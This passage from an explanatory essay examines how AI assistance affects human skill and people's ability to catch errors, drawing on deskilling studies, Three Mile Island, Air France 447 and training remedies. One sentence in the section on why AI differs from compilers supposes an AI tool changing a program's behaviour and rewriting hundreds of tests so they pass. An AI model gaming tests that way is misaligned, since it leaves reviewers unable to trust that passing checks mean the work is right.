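An experiment with logic puzzles found weaker effects. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order according to a set of rules. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and lost the participant a fraction of a point. The researchers set a smaller penalty for one group than for another.

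Everyone improved with practice, but those with cheap help improved least. Their speed rose by 1.32 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for the group with expensive help and 1.95 for the group with none. The difference between cheap help and no help was not statistically significant. In the final round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had practiced with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had practiced without help.

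About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, which may have made the differences between groups smaller. People who asked were slower in the final round than people who did not, but they chose to ask and may have differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill. The number of requests made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for this. That fits the Trio results, though it is another correlation.

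### When AI helps people learn

AI does not always get in the way of learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%.

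The 6,000 patients make this result look more certain than it is. There were only three doctors on each side, so one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned to their training. Still, AI might plausibly help here and hinder programmers because the tools do different things. The colonoscopy tool highlights something the trainee may have overlooked, and the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, whereas a coding assistant can produce a finished answer that leaves the programmer nothing to work out.

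### Do people notice their own decline?

In the short experiments, people noticed that they had learned less. The programmers with AI reported learning less about Trio than those without AI. Some said they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They gave these answers after the quiz, though, which may have shown them the gaps.

The students with the coding agent also recognized that they understood their code less well, but most still liked the agent for its speed and accuracy. Even the chatbot users, who rated their own understanding at 4.2 out of 5, preferred the idea of using an agent next time, rating it 3.9 and the chatbot 2.7. One student who rarely reviewed the agent's changes thought this would be harmful in the long run. People may therefore keep using a tool in ways they know will leave them less able to check it, especially if nobody asks them to explain the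 result.

A gradual loss of skill is much harder to notice. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, both workers and managers can fail to acknowledge skill erosion. As long as the accounting software worked, its reports didn't show whether the staff could have produced them without it.

An endoscopist would also have trouble noticing the decline. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each in the first period. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would mean finding adenomas in about 9 of those patients instead of 12, and chance can easily change the count by three. Doctors also don't see the adenomas they miss. The decline would show only in records from many patients, and only if the hospital kept separate figures for colonoscopies done without AI.

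People's performance with the tool can also be a misleading guide to what they could do without it. Wu and colleagues used people's results from the middle round of puzzles to predict their results in the final round. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

### How long do the effects last?

The experiments on learning ended within a few hours, so they show only that people knew less immediately afterwards. A programmer who skips the details of Trio today could learn them next week when something breaks, but may never learn them if an AI tool handles that fault too. These results don't show how two years of working this way would affect a junior programmer.

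The evidence on experienced people covers longer periods but is less consistent. The Polish decline appeared within about three months, the Japanese doctors showed none over three years, and the Norwegians showed no clear loss after they stopped using the tool. The accountants lost enough skill to disrupt the business, though the 2018 paper also covers how they and the company recovered. How fast a skill fades probably depends on the skill, as it does for pilots, discussed in the next section.

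### Does a weaker skill mean fewer errors caught?

None of these studies directly tests whether people who get worse at a task also get worse at checking a tool that does it, though warnings about deskilling usually assume they do. Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found without AI, not whether they noticed what the AI had missed. In the puzzle experiment, the AI was always right, so there were no errors to catch. The accounting study describes staff assessing the software's output less carefully, but it is a case study that does not compare how many errors they caught before and after their skills declined.

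The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest to testing the ability to check AI work, since people had to find faults in code. But they knew there was a fault to find, whereas someone reviewing an AI tool's work has to suspect one first, often in code that seems to run well.

Comparisons between people with different levels of skill offer mixed, indirect support. The more skilled radiologists reading mammograms and students using the rigged calculator were better at resisting errors, but this was not consistently true of the West Point cadets or Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Even where experts catch more errors, an expert who gets a little worse may not catch fewer, because they may have lost speed or fluency but kept the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

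Checking often takes less skill than doing, as with the bat-and-ball puzzle. An accountant who can no longer prepare the fixed-asset reports may still know that a machine cannot lose more value than it cost. Conversely, someone who can still do the work as well as ever without AI may have stopped checking its output.

To separate these possibilities directly, researchers could randomly assign junior programmers to work with or without an AI agent for six months, then measure how well each group programs unaided. Both groups would then review the same AI-written code, some of it seeded with errors, without knowing how many errors there were. If the group that had used the agent wrote worse code and caught fewer errors, that would support the usual assumption. If it wrote worse code but caught just as many errors, the programmers would have lost a skill they did not need for checking. The researchers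 would also have to measure how much correct code each group rejected, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

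## Which understanding must be kept, and which can be let go?

Nobody understands every detail of a modern system. An engineer who designs an airliner's wings may know little about its radios. Some people can still tell when something has gone wrong, because they know what must be true when the system works. Likewise, people who rely on AI tools don't need to keep every skill the tools replace, but they need the knowledge that helps them notice errors.

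### Five descriptions of one machine

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, studied what computer repairers and plant operators said as they worked through problems. They described the same equipment in several different ways. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he arranged these descriptions in an abstraction hierarchy, which runs from a system's purpose through its governing principles down to its parts:

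| Level | What it describes | Example from a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Making electricity and containing radioactive material |
| Abstract function | The principles it obeys, such as the flow of mass and energy | Water pumped in either stays in the system or leaves it |
| Generalized function | The standard processes it uses | Cooling the reactor core, controlling the pressure |
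| Physical function | How particular equipment works | What makes a relief valve open and close |
| Physical form | What the equipment looks like and where it is | Which light on the panel belongs to which valve |

People explain why a part exists by starting with what the system must do. A plant has a relief valve, for example, because the pressure must stay within limits. To explain a breakdown, they start with the physical fault, such as whatever jammed the valve.

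Finding the cause of a fault therefore takes knowledge of the parts, but noticing the fault may not. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, describe a working system as one that obeys constraints, meaning relations between its quantities that hold as long as nothing is broken. A fault breaks at least one of them. Suppose 100 litres of water flow into a closed tank, but its contents rise by only 60 litres. Anyone who knows that water doesn't vanish can tell that the tank leaks, even if they don't know how its valves work and nobody has listed this leak as a possible fault.

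This approach was meant to deal with faults that weren't on any list. Researchers at Risø had reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air accidents and found that the errors behind them arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that the designers had not foreseen.

However, a person can notice a broken constraint only if they can see every quantity in it. The leaking tank needs gauges for both its contents and the inflow. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* also argues that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems, so the exact number of levels may not matter much. The knowledge may also be spread across several people. In *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006) found that managers worked at the levels of purpose and principle, while operators worked at the two physical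 levels. If only the operators are watching the gauges, a broken constraint could be missed.

### What helped people operate a strange device

A person can know a great deal about a machine without knowing anything useful for operating it. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983; journal version 1984) tested whether knowing how a device works helps people operate it. Participants had to make a light flash on a panel with a switch, a selector, two buttons and several lights. Forty people learned ten procedures, eight of which were for a device with a faulty part. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram showing that the panel controlled the "phaser bank" of the starship *Enterprise*, and that power flowed from the ship's supply to a booster, then through one of two accumulators to the phasers.

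In later tests, people who had studied the diagram used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote learners. They also learned each procedure 28% faster. But the diagram took them about 19 minutes to learn and saved them only about 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so their total training took longer. The diagram helped more when people could depart from the instructions. A week later, those who had studied it took a shortcut in 48% of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16% for the rote learners.

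Understanding also made one kind of error more common. People who knew the diagram gave up on a working device without pressing the button about 49 times, compared with about 15 times for the rote learners, although the rote learners made far more errors overall. Those who knew the diagram seem to have reasoned their way to a wrong conclusion that a simple test would have corrected.

The diagram had taught several things at once, so Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them. Thirty people tried to work out how to operate the device without instructions. Some had learned how the controls connected to the parts inside, and some had heard the *Star Trek* story:

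| Average number of actions tried | No *Star Trek* story | *Star Trek* story |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know how the controls connected | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Knew how the controls connected | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The people who averaged 17.7 actions had studied the general principles of phasers, an invented physics of antimatter and "energon rings", but nothing about the controls. They did not do significantly better than people who knew nothing, but these two groups had only five people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

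The people who did well were also using a principle. They knew that power has to pass through each part to reach the next, so if the booster's light is off, neither accumulator can work. The principles that didn't help explained what happened inside the parts, which had no bearing on what to do. Kieras and Bovair concluded that the depth of people's knowledge matters much less than whether they can use it to work out how to do the task. Someone reviewing AI-written code for a payment system probably gains more from knowing what else depends on the refund records than from knowing how a processor adds two numbers.

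### What the gauges meant at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The water that cooled the reactor could no longer get rid of its heat, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both as designed. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

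The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Emergency pumps came on automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Less than five minutes into the accident, the operators cut this to under 100 gallons a minute. The reactor system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute, so the pumps were no longer replacing what escaped. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived undamaged, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

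They reduced it because another gauge led them to conclude that there was too much water. It showed the level rising in the pressurizer, a connected tank with a cushion of steam above the water. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself, so they took a high level in the pressurizer to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. They had also been trained never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion.

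The pressure and temperature gauges indicated the opposite. Water in a reactor is far hotter than 212°F, its boiling point at sea level, and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. It boils at about 545°F at 1,000 pounds per square inch, and at nearly 650°F at the plant's normal pressure of about 2,150. If the pressure falls while the temperature stays the same, the water gets closer to boiling.

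An operator could have reasoned from there. Pressure falls when water cools and shrinks, or when some of it escapes. The temperature had levelled off, so cooling couldn't explain the fall. The emergency pumps were adding water, which should have raised the pressure. So water was probably escaping. If the pressure kept falling, the remaining water would boil. The steam, which takes up much more space than water, would push water out of the reactor into the pressurizer. The level there would rise while the reactor emptied. This is what happened, and the boiling began about five and a half minutes into the accident.

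That reasoning relies on one physical relation and the fact that water has to go somewhere. It gives a reason to leave the pumps running while somebody looks for the leak, though it doesn't identify the valve. More clues appeared later. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, water collected on the floor of the building around the reactor, and the main cooling pumps shook because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators dismissed the hot pipe partly because a small leak had kept it warm before the accident.

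The operators knew in general that water in the reactor could boil, but had never had specific training in its dangers. Rasmussen suggests another reason they did not use that knowledge. People can read a gauge as what he calls a sign, which triggers a rule they already know, or as a symbol, which they use to reason about what is happening inside the machine. For instance, if a meter shows some flow through a closed valve, the rule may be to recalibrate the meter. Someone who still sees flow after recalibrating has to stop following the rule and consider a leak. Rasmussen quotes two of the operators' testimony to Congress. One said he had interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure, and the other said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure applied. None of the procedures covered what was happening.

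Mike Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, blames the training. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, when its relief valve stuck open 18 months earlier, and his crew also turned off the emergency pumps. He writes that the reactor's manufacturer assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would rise and fall together during a leak. The operators had learned this as a principle, but it is false when the leak is in the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. About a dozen operators at the two plants made the same mistake, which supports his explanation.

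Derivan worked out what was happening in time. According to Jack Devanney's retelling, based on the official inquiries and Derivan's account, the pressure stopped falling after nine minutes, although the crew had done nothing to stop it. Derivan realized the water had started to boil. At 23 minutes, he heard pressure was rising in the containment building, inferred that steam was escaping into it and had the crew close a backup valve. Even then, they left the emergency pumps off. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, so they also had more time than the crew at Three Mile Island.

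The relation between pressure, temperature and boiling held at both plants, but the rule that a high pressurizer level means the reactor has plenty of water held only while that water stayed liquid. Someone who learns a rule like that also needs to know when it stops being true.

With a better instrument, the operators could have done without this reasoning. Devanney describes a Swiss crew who, in 1974, discovered a stuck relief valve in about three minutes. A reader explains in a comment on the article that the crew's control room had an indicator of the valve's actual position.

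### What airline pilots kept and lost

Reactor operators rarely get to practise such reasoning, and neither do people who supervise other reliable machines. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised these skills. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their thoughts had strayed from the flight while the automation was on.

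The study was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much ability they had lost. But the results cast some doubt on the idea that people can hand routine work to a machine and keep their judgement. The pilots seemed weaker at knowing where the aircraft was and whether the instruments could be believed. Someone who supervises an autopilot always needs those abilities, but seldom needs to steer.

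### The case for moving up

People have long given up lower-level skills, usually with good results. Early programmers wrote instructions in the machine's own code. Programs called compilers now translate a more readable language into that code, and few programmers could still write it themselves. Giving up that skill let programmers build much larger systems, because they no longer had to keep track of where the machine stored each number.

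Calculators worried teachers in much the same way. Ellington (2003), in a meta-analysis of 54 studies of calculators in schools, found that using them did not hinder students' mathematical skills, and that skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. (The students with the rigged calculator show that people may have a skill and still not use it to check a machine.)

Practising lower-level skills such as long division or machine code also takes time away from learning how the whole system fits together. Vicente and Rasmussen note that people can't follow a complex system in full detail at once, and that moving up a level makes it simple enough to manage. The same reasoning would make AI another step up, and people who insist on doing the lower-level work themselves would understand less of what matters.

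Some programmers say they have already taken this step. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of the 331 developers whose answers were analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents and setting standards for them. One said AI let them spend their time "on architecture and judgment instead of code". However, only about 9% of the developers invited replied, and the survey recorded what they believed they could do without measuring how well they did it.

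### Why AI may be different

A compiler gives its users a kind of guarantee that an AI tool does not. The rules of a programming language determine what each program means, and the compiler has to preserve that meaning. Compilers have bugs, but their makers can test them against the rules and can fix a bug for everybody once one user finds it.

A request in English has no such rules behind it. Addy Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that two engineers working from the same specification will write programs that behave differently in many ways, without either being wrong. A specification detailed enough to settle everything would be more or less the program itself. Tests help, but people can't write a test for something they haven't thought of. Osmani's example is items turning completely transparent when the user drags them. If an AI tool changes how a program behaves and then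 rewrites hundreds of tests to match, the tests will pass whether or not anyone wanted the change.

Someone therefore has to judge the result, and people may acquire that judgement only by doing the work. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued this in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He thought programmers' main product was a theory in their heads, by which he meant an understanding of how the program relates to the work it supports, why each part is the way it is and how it could change. He described a team that took over a compiler to extend it. They had the code, full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but kept proposing additions that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers spotted the problem immediately. Naur concluded that documents cannot pass on the theory, and that newcomers have to build it by working on the program alongside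 people who already understand it.

If Naur is right, someone who only approves an AI tool's code may never build the theory. Choudhuri and colleagues call such people "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge, though their survey did not measure whether any developers had become one. Osmani describes a student team that, by its seventh week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain the reasons for the program's design. He thinks the knowledge most worth keeping is why the team chose a design and which of the program's behaviours other things depend on.

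Naur relied on a couple of cases he knew well, and the newcomers in them could not ask a tool to explain any line of code, as programmers now can. In the Trio experiment, people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it, so people may be able to build a theory of a program with AI's help. But when a tool explains its own code, it may repeat a mistake it made in the code.

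Both sides can agree that a skill is safe to drop if something else reliably catches the errors, but they disagree about whether AI users have anything like that.

### A proof that nobody reads

In one recent case, work done with an AI tool came with a guarantee that it was correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The communities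 certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

Nobody needs to read those lines to know that the theorem is true. Lean's checker is much smaller and simpler than the proof, and it checks the steps the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote them. People can leave the lines to the checker, as they leave machine code to a compiler.

But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to know that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. It is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is exactly ½. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the hypothesis in only a few lines.

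Suppose someone wrote a Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis that covered only zeros whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be true whatever it claimed about them. Lean would accept a short, valid proof, and a careless reader might think it settled the hypothesis. A mathematician who knew roughly where the zeros lie would see that the condition excluded all of them.

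The definitions behind the statement matter just as much, because if the zeta function is defined incorrectly, the proof is about a different function. Mathematicians can test the definition against values they know, such as π²/6 when the input is 2. They also need to check the proof's assumptions, which Lean can list, in case one of them already assumes the conclusion.

The case supports moving up, but on the terms set by those who think AI is different. The guarantee came from Lean, not from Claude, and people who know the mathematics still have to judge the statement. The check also shows that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will need something like Naur's theory, which the checker can't give them. They could more realistically start with a later version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed with his own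 computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Most work also lacks the two things that made this case safe: a few lines that define success exactly, and a machine that can check millions of lines against them. No such definition exists for a good contract or a sensible treatment plan. Osmani argues that with ordinary software, people often discover what they want only while building it.

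### Choosing what to keep

For any task they hand to a tool, people can ask what would reveal a mistake. If an independent check would reliably catch it, they can let go of the skill needed to do the task, as long as somebody still understands what the check covers. If only a person would catch it, that person has to keep the knowledge needed to notice it. If nothing would reveal a serious mistake, someone needs to learn more or build a check before relying on the tool.

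| Task | What would reveal an error | What people can let go | What somebody should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a program into machine code | Tests of the compiler, and its many other users | Writing machine code | What the program is supposed to do |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Lean, for the steps; a mathematician, for the statement | Checking each step | What the statement and its definitions mean |
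| Preparing reports on a firm's machines and buildings | Usually an accountant | Preparing the reports quickly by hand | Why each expense is the size it is, and that the total can't exceed what the machine cost |
| Cooling a reactor | The operators, where no gauge shows the fault directly | How each valve works inside | How pressure, temperature and boiling are related |

The knowledge in the last column is mostly about what conditions a right answer must meet, what depends on what, and when a familiar rule stops working. Little of it is about how parts work inside, although whoever repairs the valve will need to know that too. Keeping this knowledge may still take some practice at the work itself, as the examples of the pilots and Naur's newcomers suggest.

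People are poor judges of whether they have such knowledge. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to explain in writing, step by step, how some of them worked, and then to rate themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain exposed gaps they had not known about. This illusion of explanatory depth, as Rozenblit and Keil called it, was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films. Someone who correctly believes they know how to use a tool may therefore still overestimate how well they understand what it does.

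The illusion was strongest for devices whose workings people could see, perhaps because they mistook seeing the parts for understanding them. Readable AI-written code with a tidy summary may have the same effect. Trying to explain something tests understanding better than asking yourself whether you understand it. An accountant who relies on software for the reports could pick one machine and, before opening the report, work out on paper what this year's expense should be and why.

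## What practice and training keep the fundamentals alive?

Airlines and nuclear plants have spent decades trying to keep people able to do work that machines normally do. Medicine is now considering similar measures, and researchers have tested several ways of learning with AI. Hardly any of this research measured whether people caught more of a tool's errors, so the evidence for most of these practices is indirect.

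### Pitch and power on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus with 228 people on board was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), the speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the copilot at the controls raised the nose too far. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody survived.

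Pilots can control their speed without a working gauge by setting engine power and pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. At a given weight and altitude, each combination of the two produces a particular speed in steady flight. A pilot who sets the pitch and power that normally hold level flight will therefore get roughly the normal speed, whatever the gauge shows.

Just before the failure, the nose was about 2.5° above the horizon, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, a summary of the accident. It soon rose past 10°. At first the engines were running at 84% on the standard scale of fan speed, when level flight needed 95%. Yet the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and most of the energy for that climb came from its own speed. If the engines do no more than balance the drag, then

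speed lost each second = gravity × rate of climb ÷ speed.

The aircraft was flying at about 240 metres a second and climbing at 7,000 feet a minute, or about 36 metres a second. The loss of speed is therefore 9.8 × 36 ÷ 240, or about 1.5 metres a second every second, which adds up to 6% of the aircraft's speed in ten seconds. A pilot needs to know only that an airliner near its maximum height cannot hold its nose at 10° for long, which is a reason to lower the nose even when every speed reading is suspect. BEA concluded that understanding the physics of high-altitude flight could have helped the pilots considerably to see the danger and start a descent in time.

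Air France's manual had 38 pages on high-altitude flight, but BEA took the climb as a likely sign that the pilots had not fully absorbed this material. They had trained for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but the session included none of the fault messages that filled their screen that night. BEA suggests that the copilot may have been aiming for a pitch of 12.5°, which he remembered from the procedure for a stall during take-off. That number, like the rule about the pressurizer at Three Mile Island, was right only under other conditions.

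Other crews might not have done better. BEA found no sign that crews who had earlier lost their speed readings in cruise used the emergency manoeuvre for the problem, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The Air France pilots had only 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the main stall warning, and another alarm was sounding for 34 of them. They needed to have practised using pitch and power while startled, as well as read about it.

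### Does flying by hand keep the knowledge alive?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) cites an analysis of flight data that found an increase in manual handling errors, and recommends practice in training and on normal flights when the workload is low. A later alert, FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), puts "pitch and power basics" first in its list of what manual flying requires. By then, the FAA had also added flying by hand without reliable airspeed to airlines' required training.

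Not all airlines followed the first alert. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that two of the nine airlines its auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to fly manually only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said they rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The FAA had not checked whether manual flying had increased. Its officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but nobody had analysed industry-wide data to confirm this.

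The audit also describes a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots, who flew with only the basic instruments that would remain after an automation failure. A score of 4 out of 5 met the FAA's standard, but the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

One explanation is that pilots often steer by hand while following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the aircraft. This gives them practice at steering but little reason to work out what pitch and power they need. This explanation would also fit the simulator study in which Boeing 747 pilots had more trouble with mental tasks than with steering. On Air France 447, the bars disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the copilot should raise the nose. The FAA recommends that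 pilots also practise with the bars switched off.

Practice may also need to include surprises. Airlines tend to rehearse the same emergencies, so pilots know what is coming. The audit cites a 2013 NASA study which found that responses learned this way may not carry over to real flights. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) therefore recommends unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. Airlines can choose other ways to meet the training rules.

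Nobody knows how much manual flying is enough. The FAA warns airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence to support them. The 747 study tested its pilots only once, so it can't show how quickly mental flying skills fade, although an FAA safety handout cites it as showing that they "erode quickly if not practiced".

### An engineer on every shift

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required each nuclear plant to have a shift technical adviser, whose main job was to understand the plant. The adviser needed a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent education, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. While the operators followed their procedures, the adviser could check whether the readings made physical sense. At Three Mile Island, someone in that role might have realized that the water was close to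 boiling.

This puts someone who understands the fundamentals in the control room without requiring every operator to have an engineer's education, but it costs an extra salary on every shift. In 1985, the Commission began allowing plants to give the role to a senior operator with the right education. That saves money, but a senior operator who is busy running the plant is less able to assess it with detachment.

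The second approach was to strengthen the same knowledge in all operators. In 2011, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, warned its members about weaknesses in "operator fundamentals". The term covered watching the plant's indications closely, controlling changes precisely, leaning towards caution, working well as a team, and understanding the plant's design and the science behind it. Only the last counts as fundamentals in the sense used here, but the others affect whether operators use that understanding, for example by checking the pressure gauge to judge whether water will boil.

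It is hard to tell how much either measure helped. Every American plant had to appoint advisers at about the same time, while the industry was rewriting its emergency procedures and installing meters that showed how close the water was to boiling. The Institute shares most of its reports only with its members, so outsiders have little evidence for judging its programme.

### Medicine has proposals but few results

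Medical educators worry most about never-skilling. In *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) warn that newly trained doctors may be most at risk because they have little experience working without AI. They don't discuss remedies, which they say are complex and depend on the setting.

Others have proposed that trainees reason through a case before they see the AI's answer, that hospitals periodically turn the AI off, and that doctors are regularly tested without it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, cites a proposal for breast cancer screening to reveal the AI's output only after the human reader has decided. *Agents That Teach*, by Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), mentions similar ideas from medicine and aviation, including a minimum amount of unaided practice.

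None of these proposals yet has outcome data showing that it prevents never-skilling or helps doctors catch AI errors. The research behind them is also thin. Natali and colleagues searched systematically for medical papers on deskilling by AI and included 22, of which six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure deskilling or to distinguish it from never-skilling.

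The colonoscopy studies give some indirect but conflicting evidence about periods with the AI off. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI on some days, while doctors at the Japanese hospital also alternated and showed no decline. If AI caused the Polish decline, regular days without AI were not enough to prevent it.

Real cases take a long time to reveal a decline in unaided performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one at the usual 5% significance threshold, a hospital would need about 820 of a doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after it. At the Polish doctors' pace, each set would take almost five years. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would be much faster, because the hospital could choose cases with something to find and give every doctor the same ones. But watching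 a recording is easier than steering the camera, so such a test would cover only part of the skill.

### Chatbots that give hints

The evidence from students is better because researchers can randomly assign them to different tools and then give everyone the same exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised grades during practice by 48% but lowered them by 17% on a later exam without AI. The tutor also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

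A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the ordinary chatbot was a great success. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students did not notice the harm either, and that most practice conversations with the ordinary chatbot included a request for a solution. The researchers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so giving hints was not its only advantage. The tutor prevented the loss, but its students did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

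Withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and anyone can get the answers from another chatbot. Maier and colleagues therefore tested whether people would use an unrestricted assistant more wisely if it showed them how they were using it. They had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some people saw short metacognitive feedback, which is feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problems. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used guidance or no help, but only 1 if they had requested the full answer.

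| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the combined groups, people who received feedback averaged about 65% on the test, and those who used AI without feedback averaged 60%. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores. Feedback mainly helped people stop asking for answers once they had started. After requesting one full answer, people requested the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

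The evidence for feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and both main results would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. People took the test straight after practising, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. Feedback also only brought people level with those who had practised without AI. The assistant's answers were meant to be correct, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice wrong ones.

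Mehra and colleagues built a prototype that applies a related idea to professional programming. It tracks a coding agent's changes, shows the programmer questions about concepts they may not understand, and provides a short lesson if they can't answer. The questions wait in a queue so they don't interrupt the work. The researchers have not yet tested whether programmers learn from it, and busy programmers might ignore the queue.

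### What exams without AI reveal

Yao studied competitive programmers, who have much stronger reasons to learn. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not supervise its users, so they can use AI. Some also competed in two international contests that supervise competitors in person and ban AI, as do their qualifying rounds.

Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs that it would probably leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries to fix bugs. Among users who had not reached the supervised contests, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the group's average gain. Among those who had reached the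 contests, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

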